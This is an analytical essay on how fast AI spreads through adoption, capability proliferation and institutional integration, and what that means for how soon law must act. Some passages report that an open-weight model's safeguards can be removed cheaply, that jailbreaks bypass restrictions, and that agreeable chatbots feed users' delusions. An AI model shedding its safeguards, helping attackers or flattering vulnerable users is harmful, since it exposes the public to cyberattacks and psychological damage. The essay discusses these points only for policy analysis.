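# Three meanings of "AI diffusion" in arguments about whether law has time to adapt

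## The argument that slow diffusion gives law time

In debates about AI policy, "diffusion" means the spread of AI through a society after someone has built it. Economists and sociologists already used the word for the spread of tractors and telephones. Applied to AI, it covers three processes that are easy to confuse: people and firms start to use AI systems, more actors become able to build or run a system with a given ability, and organisations rebuild their work around AI. These processes run at different speeds, which matters when a writer uses the speed of diffusion to argue how soon governments should legislate.

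Such views rest on what legal scholars call the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than statutes do. Larry Downes stated it as a law in 2009, which Thierer (2018) quotes with approval in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". The problem can arise because no rule covers a new technology, or because circumstances have changed since a rule was written. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) gives the example of a US statute in which Congress tied clean-air duties to an ozone standard without allowing for changes to that standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep updating it. For AI, *How Not to Embarrass the Future*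 (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) points to bills in California and New York that attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The drafters wanted to reach only the very largest models, but many more models have passed the threshold or soon will.

### The argument and its mirror image

Slow diffusion looks like a way out of the pacing problem. If a technology takes decades to reach the places where it can do damage, it matters less that it changes quickly in the laboratory. Set out in steps, the thought is this:

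1. AI diffuses slowly.
2. AI's harms arrive only as AI diffuses.
3. Legislators can put rules in force within the time that diffusion takes.
4. So law has time.

This is a pacing argument, one that uses the speed of AI to draw a conclusion about how soon, or how fast, law must act. Premise 1 has historical support. The tractor appeared in 1892, and according to Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* (2025), only 4% of American farms had one by 1920. For AI, the best-known support is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's normal-technology thesis, which holds that AI's effects will unfold over decades and under human control, like those of electricity or the internet. Premise 3 is about legal lead time, the time from noticing a problem to having an enforceable rule in operation. Premise 2, which connects the other two, is the easiest to overlook.

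Few people state this argument outright. Andrew Askland comes close in his introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues, though he is writing about emerging technologies in general. He describes, and rejects, the view that law should wait until a new technology crosses "an impact threshold" and take note only as research nears application. He replies that lawyers who follow a technology from the start will understand it better when they have to rule on it. He also argues that technologies can become locked in. Once people have connected a technology to other economic and technical systems, changing it becomes difficult or impossible, even where a different design would plainly have been better.

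Lock-in is a problem for premise 3, which treats the arrival of harm as the deadline for law. Legislators may lose the chance to intervene easily well before any harm appears. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) uses the standard name for this problem, the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, governments can still intervene but cannot tell what the effects will be; by the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. If that is right, a slow technology gives legislators time only if they act early.

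One can favor slow lawmaking without believing that AI is diffusing slowly. Dickinson and Frazier accept that AI is outpacing legislatures, but they write that "time is not of the essence" and would rather see legislators do nothing than legislate in haste. They argue that hurried lawmakers get the details wrong, and that statutes are hard to remove because firms and lobbies grow up around them. Evidence that AI was diffusing twice as fast as anyone had thought would leave most of their argument intact, but it would seriously weaken the numbered argument above.

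The same materials yield the opposite conclusion:

1. AI diffuses fast.
2. AI's harms arrive as AI diffuses.
3. At their usual pace, legislators cannot put rules in force within that time.
4. So law must start now, or move faster.

Kevin Frazier has also written on this side, in an opinion piece titled *We need to address the 'pacing problem' before AI gets out of control*. The record of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, offers some support for this view. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, scholars have observed that companies rolled out generative AI faster than governments made policy, and that many of its risks became apparent only when the systems were already in wide use.

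The slow-diffusion argument assumes that AI cannot do harm before it diffuses, so waiting is safe until then. The fast-diffusion argument assumes something closer to the claim that harm will follow once AI has diffused. A person can accept either assumption and reject the other. Suppose one capable attacker with the right model could cause a disaster while the rest of the world ignores AI. That would refute the first assumption if diffusion means widespread use, but not if the model counts as diffused once the attacker has it.

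### Rogers and the S-curve

Much of the vocabulary comes from the American sociologist Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). Rogers studied how people take up new ideas, practices and objects, and he described diffusion as communication about an innovation "through certain channels over time among the members of a social system". Van Wormer, in *Adoption of Innovations Explained*, draws the distinction on which the theory depends, between adoption by an individual and diffusion through a population. A farmer adopting a tractor hears about it, forms an opinion, decides, buys one, and later feels confirmed in the purchase or regrets it. Tractors diffuse through many such decisions, with each new owner making the next farmer's decision a little easier.

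Rogers sorted adopters by how early they adopt: the first 2.5% are innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, the next 34% the early majority, the next 34% the late majority, and the last 16% laggards. Cumulative adoption follows an S-curve over time, flat at first, then steep, then flat again when few people are left to adopt. According to *Diffusion of Innovations*, the curve "takes off" at about 10 to 20% adoption, when enough people use the innovation for it to spread by word of mouth.

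A simple mathematical form for such a curve is the logistic. If F is the share of the population that has adopted, then

dF/dt = rF(1 − F)

so new adoptions depend on how many people already use the thing and can recommend it (F), on how many remain to persuade (1 − F), and on a constant r for how readily it catches on. One consequence bears directly on premise 1. On a logistic curve, the climb from 1% to 10% takes slightly longer than the climb from 10% to 50%. A low figure early on is therefore weak evidence that diffusion will stay slow. It is also weak evidence of a coming boom, since plenty of innovations stall near the bottom and never trace the rest of the S.

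Rogers named five qualities of an innovation that affect how steeply the curve rises: its advantage over what people already have, its fit with their habits and values, how hard it is to understand, how easily they can try it, and how visible the results are to others. A chatbot that anyone can try for free in a minute scores well on at least one of these, while a hospital's diagnostic system, which needs staff training and a change of procedure, scores worse.

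The curve also depends on which event counts as adoption. In *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, Fichman and Kemerer (1999) compared when firms acquired three software technologies with when they put them to work. They found moderate gaps for relational databases and a family of high-level programming languages, and a very large gap for computer-aided software engineering tools, which were meant to automate parts of programming. Many firms had bought these tools, but few were really using them. A plot of purchases alone would have suggested that the tools were on their way to becoming universal. Fichman and Kemerer called the difference between acquisition and use an assimilation gap. Swanson, in *How Is an IT Innovation Assimilated*, recounts that later writers used "assimilation" for what happens inside an organisation and kept "diffusion" for spread across organisations. For Swanson,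 assimilation ends when a firm takes the technology for granted and no longer sees it as separate from the work.

### Three meanings of diffusion

Rogers's S-curve best fits *user adoption*, in which individuals or firms decide to use AI, and researchers can measure how many use it, how often and for how long. The research on assimilation is closer to *institutional integration*, in which organisations change workflows, roles, rules and liability so that their work depends on AI. Neither is much use for studying *capability spread*, also called proliferation, in which more actors become able to build, run or obtain an AI system with a given ability. Rogers mostly assumed that a product such as the tractor was already on sale and studied who bought it. With AI, the main question is often who could obtain a system, whether or not they ever use it.

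People usually measure capability spread as a lag behind the frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. For example, Yusuf Mahmood told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese frontier AI was generally thought to be about seven months behind America's. This figure doesn't measure how many people in either country use AI.

| Meaning | What to count | What slows it | Typical measure | A harm that depends on it |
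|---|---|---|---|---|
| User adoption | People or firms using AI, and how much | Habit, price, doubt about the benefit | Share of a population that used AI in the past month | Emotional dependence on chatbots among teenagers |
| Capability spread | Actors able to build, run or obtain a system with a given ability | Cost of training, scarcity of chips and expertise, secrecy | Months until others match a frontier model | Cyberattacks by people who previously lacked the skill |
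| Institutional integration | Organisations whose work depends on AI | Retraining, redesign of work, old equipment, liability | Share of a firm's projects that rely on AI; time needed to replace it | Failure of essential services when a shared model fails |

Deployment, which means making a capability available in a product or service, does not belong in any row of the table, because a company can deploy a feature that nobody uses. To estimate how much time the law has to address a particular harm, it helps to identify the limiting process, which must finish before the harm can occur. In the table's examples, the limiting process differs from row to row, so the speed of the process in one row does not establish how long legislators have to deal with a harm in another.

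### Chinese open-weight models in American firms

On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives published a report that shows the three processes in one case. John Moolenaar of Michigan chairs the Select Committee on China, and Andrew Garbarino of New York chairs Homeland Security. The report examines American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. The accompanying press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), describes an inquiry into where the models come from, how companies acquire them, and whether American developers offer a cheap enough alternative.

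Much of the spread of capability was complete on the day the developers posted the weights. In their foreword to the report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner, the chairmen write that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products. They cite an American frontier developer's finding that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, so its finding calls for some caution, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that users can strip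 out the model's safeguards for about $4,400, reducing its refusals of harmful requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

The chairmen's example of harm is a series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used an open-source tool from China, powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker needed access to a capable model, and it made no difference how many American companies had adopted one.

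Airbnb and DoorDash are two examples of user adoption. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so a researcher tracking payments to developers would have missed both. Chinese models also made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the report. Download counts can overstate use, though, because a download is an acquisition in Fichman and Kemerer's sense and may never lead to use.

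Press coverage overstated the report's warning about how hard it would be for firms to replace these models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarised the report as warning that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the foreword, those figures come from the history of removing network equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, for which Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme. The chairmen write that replacing AI models "can take months of work". DoorDash similarly estimated up to six months for one model embedded in a larger system, and told investigators that it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately.

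Removing Chinese models from the economy as a whole may still take longer than months, because somebody has to find them first. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base from China's Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. Customers who had arranged their work around Cursor could hardly plan to replace a Chinese model they did not know they were using. The chairmen fear that such integration will deepen until removal does take years.

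The slow-diffusion argument has some merit when applied to that fear, because most of DoorDash's uses are still easy to reverse and Congress could act before that changes. It doesn't apply to the Zhipu weights, because no slow process remains to give Congress time. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Such a rule could hold back adoption and integration among the firms it covers, but it wouldn't affect a copy already on an attacker's computer.

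## User adoption: how many people use AI, and how much

User adoption happens in steps. A person gets access to an AI system, tries it, and may then start to use it regularly. Fewer people use it for a good part of the day. Researchers can ask about any of these steps, and the "adoption rate" they report depends heavily on which one they choose.

### From access to intensive use

Access is the easy step, since anyone with a phone can open a chatbot for free. The newest US figure for trial comes from *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026), which reports that 75% of American adults have used generative AI, up from 45% two years earlier. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, presumably welcomes a high number, but asking people whether they have ever used something produces high numbers regardless of who asks.

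The figure is lower when researchers ask about current use. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a monitor updated on 18 November 2026, reports that 62% of US adults were using generative AI in May. Nearly 90% of those users used it every week and only a quarter used it every day, which works out to roughly 55% and 15% of all adults. Other pollsters, with different samples and wordings, find more daily use, including Wham, whose figure is 30%.

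Intensity of use is measured in time rather than number of users. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that people had help from generative AI during 6.3% of US work hours in the second quarter of 2026. American adoption can therefore be accurately reported as 75%, 62%, 15% or 6%, depending on the measure.

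An adoption rate depends on the country as much as on the step of adoption being measured. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 53% "population-level adoption" within three years of generative AI's launch. According to the note under the chart, this figure comes from a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, but it is easy to mistake for a worldwide one because it appears alongside remarks on how adoption varies between countries. To compare countries, the same chapter uses estimates from Microsoft, which put the United States at 28.3% in the second half of 2025, in 24th place and far behind the United Arab Emirates at 64%. That US rate is little more than half the survey's, though both are for about the same time.

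### The 2024 survey

People arguing about the pace of AI often cite the figures that about 40% of American adults use generative AI and that it assists only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Both come from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), which reports the first nationally representative US survey of generative AI use. The survey collected 5,014 online responses in August 2024 from members of a commercial panel aged 18 to 64. The paper weights the responses to match the government's monthly labour survey on age, education, occupation and other traits. Respondents read a short definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Those who had heard of it then said whether they used it for their job, on how many days in the past week, and for how long on those days. They answered similar questions about use outside work.

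The economists found that 39.4% used generative AI at work or elsewhere, 32% had used it in the past week, and about 11% had used it every day. Among people with jobs, 28% used it for work.

The economists could only estimate hours of use as a range, because respondents chose between 15 minutes or less, 15 minutes to an hour, and more than an hour a day. For example, someone who used AI on some but not all workdays and chose the middle bracket could have used it just once for 15 minutes, or for 59 minutes on every workday but one. In a 40-hour, five-day week, that is between 0.6% and 9.8% of working time. The economists calculated this range for every respondent and added up the results, which gave a total of between 0.5% and 3.5% of all work hours. The total is small mainly because 76% of workers contributed no hours to it.

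An invented workforce makes the shrinkage easier to see. Suppose 60% of workers are users, half of them use AI on a given day, and those who do use it for 30 minutes of an eight-hour day:

0.60 × 0.50 × 30/480 ≈ 0.019

AI then assists about 1.9% of work hours. If the other 40% of workers used AI as lightly as current users do, the share would rise only to 3.1%. If instead all current users used it for an hour every day, the share would reach 7.5%. Once most people are users, further growth in hours has to come mostly from people using AI more.

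The economists have since restated the 39.4% figure, so comparing it with the latest 62% overstates growth. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, their 2026 column for Equitable Growth, reports that the share of adults using AI rose from 45% in August 2024 to 62% in May 2026, a gain of 17 percentage points, not 23. The share of workers using AI for their jobs rose from 33% to 45% over the same period.

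### Faster than the PC and the internet?

Bick, Blandin and Deming also compared generative AI with two earlier technologies. They measured adoption of each from its first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022. After two years, about 39% of working-age Americans used generative AI, compared with 20% for the internet. PC use was 20% after three years, the earliest point with data.

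AI's lead over the PC came from home use. Adoption at work was similar, with 28% of employed people using generative AI after two years and 25% using a PC after three. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference at home to portability and cost. A family in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine, whereas chatbot users already had a device and an internet connection.

A free product exposes people to its risks just as a paid one does, so price doesn't matter when counting how many people AI could harm. But free use is weaker evidence of how much people value AI. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, which argues that AI has been adopted at record speed, reports that ChatGPT's paying users grew from 6 million to 20 million between January 2024 and April 2025. All users grew from 110 million to 500 million, so the paying share fell from about 5.5% to 4%. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that the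 average American user got $125 a month of value from generative AI in early 2026, beyond what they paid. The estimate for the median user was $11.40, so a minority of users evidently get most of the benefit.

Much of AI's lead over the internet also dates from AI's first two years. Since then, AI adoption has risen by about ten percentage points a year, according to the restated figures. Internet adoption rose from 20% to 60% between its second and seventh years, or eight points a year. The comparison slightly overstates even this small lead because the internet data cover all ages, while the AI survey excludes everyone over 64.

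The comparison also depends on the starting date. Epoch AI notes that counting from GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT, would add two years. AI would then have taken between five and six years to reach 60%, against six or seven for the internet. But the internet also existed before 1995, so anyone who uses an earlier starting date for AI should be ready to use an earlier one for the internet.

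The best-known chart of AI's speed shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor called it perhaps the most misleading "rapid adoption" meme. Social networks start slowly because they are of little use until other people join, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix charged a subscription for a limited catalogue. Threads, which Meta built on top of Instagram, grew about as fast as ChatGPT but was then something of a disappointment. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the chart covers curious early users over a period too short for anyone to have changed how they work.

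They are right that two months of sign-ups prove little. They also point out that ChatGPT apparently grew only from 100 million to 200 million users over the following year. That point is weaker now, because growth later sped up again, and by Epoch AI's figures ChatGPT had 500 million users by April 2025.

### "Deployment is not diffusion"

Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly that "deployment is not diffusion". When OpenAI adds a capability to ChatGPT, hundreds of millions of people have access to it within days. Commentators then say it has been rapidly adopted, although nobody has yet counted who uses it, for how long, or for what. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI released the first of them, fewer than 1% of users were using one on any given day.

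They make the same complaint about surveys of professions. A majority of American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but the survey counted transcribing dictated notes as use. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast. Someone who started using the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while prices fell and websites multiplied. With AI, people have to decide whether to use each new capability as soon as they hear of it, and they feel rushed even when they decide not to.

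Epoch AI answers this objection well by counting regular use instead of sign-ups. It estimates that 10% of Americans used ChatGPT weekly just under two years after launch, and 30% did about six months later. For comparison, Epoch AI looked at how long household technologies such as electricity and microwaves took to reach various shares of American homes, and extended the trend to 2022. The trend predicted about 8 years to reach 10% and 10.5 years to reach 30%. Even daily use of ChatGPT had reached 7.4% of Americans by March 2025. Epoch AI concedes that owning an appliance is different from using an app, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

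To estimate how much each person uses AI, Epoch AI relied on a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company's systems were handling 50 times as many tokens in October 2024 as in November 2023. Tokens are the small chunks of text that models read and write. The number of users had grown about threefold at most, so tokens per user may have risen by up to 20 times. This is weak evidence about people's habits, because token counts also rise when a model writes longer answers to the same questions.

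The example of the thinking models is also out of date, partly by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically selects whether to use extended thinking, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. Few of the new users had decided to adopt them. Deployment is still different from use, but use can follow deployment almost at once when a company changes the default in a product that people already open every day.

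### What the 2026 data add on intensity

Researchers now have better numbers on how much people use AI. *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, both by Kemp, describe Gallup's surveys of American workers, which cover the year to mid-2026. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports polls of the general public by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos.

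| US measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers using AI in their job at least a few times a year | 45% (Q3 2025) | 52% (Q2 2026) | Kemp |
| Workers using it a few times a week or more | 23% (Q3 2025) | 30% (Q2 2026) | Kemp |
| Workers using it daily | 10% (Q3 2025) | 15% (Q2 2026) | Kemp |
| Adults using AI at least six days a week | 8% (March 2026) | 19% (August 2026) | Edelman |
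| Employed adults who used generative AI for work last week | 28.2% (Q3 2024) | 39.2% (Q2 2026) | The FRED Blog |
| Share of work hours assisted | 4.1% (late 2024) | 6.3% (Q2 2026) | The FRED Blog |

The 4.1% for late 2024 does not mean that use had jumped since the August survey, because the newer series estimates hours differently. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, it has finer brackets at the top, including one for more than four hours a day, and takes the midpoint between the lower and upper bounds.

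Gallup's figures suggest deeper use, with daily users rising from about 22% of all AI users at work in 2025 to 29% in 2026. Hours per user grew much less, from about 5.8 in a 40-hour week in late 2024 to about 6.4 in mid-2026, calculated by dividing assisted hours by the share of people who used AI that week. New users account for roughly three-quarters of the growth in assisted hours.

Edelman's figures could overturn this picture. The March poll had 2,021 respondents, according to Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use*, so the rise from 8% to 19% is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The other series end in the spring, so they can't show a jump over the summer. Wham's 30% for daily use in November fits a continuing rise, but it comes from a different pollster, and two points from one poll plus one from another are weak evidence of a trend. The claim that most people barely use AI was fair in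 2024 and looks weaker every quarter, but it is too early to say that most users now use it heavily.

People doing the same job also differ a great deal in how they use AI. In the working paper behind the Equitable Growth column, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they performed, and which of those they did with AI. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations more than 20% of workers used AI, but no task had an adoption rate above 70%. Workers with at least six months' experience of AI used it for more of their tasks, which suggests that learning to use it takes a one-off effort, after which people find further uses. If so, people will keep using AI for more of their tasks even after the number of users levels off.

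Time may also become a poor measure of how intensively people use AI. Someone who gives an AI agent an instruction and leaves it to work for three hours might report five minutes of use. Growth is much faster among the heaviest users. Epoch AI estimates that the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's own researchers has recently been doubling about every month. A count of users would not show that growth if all those researchers were already users.

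Even heavy personal use does not necessarily change an organisation. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) describes a Gallup survey in which frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, while most reported no change in how much they collaborated. Surveys of firms measure something closer to institutional integration, so their adoption rates are not interchangeable with the ones here.

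### Harms that need only a user

Some harms require only a person and a chatbot. They can occur without an employer buying a system, a school revising its rules or a hospital retraining its staff. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the spread of AI companions and "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot that readily agrees with its user can feed delusions. They write that both took most observers by surprise. The speed of such a harm is limited by how quickly one person goes from trying a chatbot to using it heavily. A lonely teenager can install a companion app and come to depend on it while most of the population has never tried one.

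At work, institutions influence even individual use. In the 2024 survey, 83% of workers whose employers encouraged them to use generative AI did so, compared with 7% of other workers. Outside work, no institution plays this role. Among people who used AI in their own time, about 32% had used it for health and wellness and 21% for support with friends or family. Bad advice on either can do damage without a doctor or counsellor being involved. Students can also rely heavily on AI whatever their school's policy is, and Stanford HAI notes recent evidence that such reliance may slow the development of skills.

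The number of people harmed by AI depends on how many use it. Stanford HAI cites an estimate of 115 million adult users in the United States in early 2026. If a harm affected one in 10,000 of them, it would affect 11,500 people. A company testing the product on a few thousand volunteers might not see any cases.

Mass use doesn't guarantee that a predicted harm will occur, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the widely expected use of AI to manipulate elections has not materialised. But where a harm does come from individual use, the slow-diffusion argument is of little use to legislators, because that diffusion has largely happened. Legislators now drafting laws on companion chatbots, for example, are regulating products that people already use. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that policymakers have much time in such cases either, and write that institutions will have to "react nimbly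 to unforeseeable impacts".

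## Capability spread: how more actors gain the same ability

Other harms, such as a cyberattack on a bank, can come from very few people, so surveys of users are little help in judging the risk. That risk depends on how many actors could obtain a model with the relevant ability, and how long after the first developer they could obtain it.

### Routes from one developer to many

The slowest route is for other developers to train their own model once training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) give two examples in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard set of photographs cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Machine learning chips were doubling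 in performance per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of image recognition every nine months. Together, those trends would cut costs by a factor of about 3.6 a year, compared with about 3.8 and 3.2 in the two examples.

Models also get cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Running a model can cost an attacker very little. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on long simulated cyberattacks, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one attempt cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models. An attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu (now called Z.ai), and $1.19 with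 DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. In Epoch AI's data, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. DeepSeek trained a version of that model on outputs from its own, much larger R1, and it scored 62%, about what OpenAI's o1-mini had scored four months earlier. Developers can do the same with a closed model by paying for access and recording the answers. Observers disagree about how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) favours the simpler explanation that Z.ai's latest model is strong because the company is very good at what it does and has been working on this line of models for years.

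Paid access gives many people an ability at once, but the developer can still filter requests, ban customers or withdraw the model. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that users can get around many safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model ignore its restrictions. They also discuss leaks and theft. Meta's Llama, for example, leaked online one week after the company had offered it to researchers on request. The cost of stealing a model depends on the developer's security, so a model that cost $100 million to train may be no harder to copy than one that cost $1 million.

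Open-weight release spreads a capability furthest, because the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model. The developer still chooses whether to release the weights, and can widen access in stages. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments.

### How long a follower has to wait

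Pilz and colleagues model what happens if training costs keep falling. They describe an *access effect*, which lets more actors afford a given level of performance, and a *performance effect*, which lets actors get better performance from a given budget. The performance effect helps the leaders as much as anyone. In their illustration, a few large investors reach a new ability first, followed by companies that spend heavily without trying to lead. Individuals and academics reach it last, when the large investors already have something better.

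The access effect can be written as a waiting time. Suppose the first developer spends C on training, a follower has a budget of B, and the cost of matching the first model falls by a factor of r every year. After t years that cost is C/rᵗ, and the follower can afford it once this equals B. Solving for t gives

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

If C is $100 million and B is $1 million, the follower waits about 4.2 years at r = 3 and 2 years at r = 10. The budgets are only for illustration, but r = 3 is close to the historical examples above.

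The wait grows with the logarithm of the cost, so even a much higher development cost delays followers only modestly. At r = 3, a follower waits just 2.1 years longer for an ability that costs ten times as much to develop. Someone with $10,000 would catch up with the $100 million model after 8.4 years. Followers can also raise more money, and if a follower's budget doubles every year, the 4.2-year wait falls to 2.6 years.

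Over the same period, the performance effect improves what the leader can build. By the time the follower trains its $1 million model, the leader's unchanged budget of $100 million buys what would have cost $10 billion at the start. The leader is as far ahead as ever, but anyone with $1 million can now train a model with the old ability. A country's or company's lasting lead is therefore no evidence that a dangerous ability has stayed rare.

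Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models to detect and block attacks by people with weaker ones, but they caution that some abilities favour the attacker regardless. For example, a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat worse model. The leaders' advantage also shrinks where better performance stops being useful, as happened with software that reads handwritten digits once its accuracy passed 99% in the early 2000s. Similarly, a better model may add little for an attacker facing an old, badly maintained network that a weaker model can already break into.

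The model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant and that everyone benefits equally from efficiency improvements. In reality, the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their improvements secret, both of which extend their lead. The model also assumes that actors can use only what they train themselves, which makes abilities seem to spread far more slowly than they do.

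Open release shows why, because someone who downloads a model doesn't have to pay any of C. The 4.2-year wait disappears, and only the cost of running the model remains. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time before others can reproduce a new ability the "critical period". They note that publishing a model's parameters lets others skip the cost barrier, and that this can't be reversed. If ten developers can match the frontier within six months and only one of them publishes its model, everyone else still waits only six months.

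### The lag between the frontier and open-weight models

In practice, the time that matters is therefore the lag between the best closed model and the best open-weight one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the newest estimate by counting the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

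Other estimates range from about four to eight months, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the leading model by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. This test is lenient, because the open model needs to beat the earlier leader in only 5% of resampled sets of scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. It adds that the true lag may be larger, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models.

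The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. It used a method borrowed from school examinations, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty δ, the probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, the model looked only about two months behind. It scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, which lessens the concern that an American agency might have reasons to rate a Chinese model harshly.

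Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, which would explain at least part of this difference. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analysed 17 benchmarks, also found that open models lagged further on private benchmarks (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months). Private tests are probably the better guide to the risk of misuse, because a real target won't resemble a question the model was trained on.

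There are two direct measurements of cyberattack ability. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the leading closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it did about as well as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* has since measured GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a person.

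| Source | Date | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Days to reach earlier frontier scores | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Ergo) |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
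| CAISI | May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures suggest that open models are gaining, since it had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for cyber ability through most of 2025. Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite, since its average lag for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that measuring every generation of models on one fixed set of benchmarks is a mistake, because each benchmark suits models from a particular era. The lag looks like zero on an old test that every new model passes.

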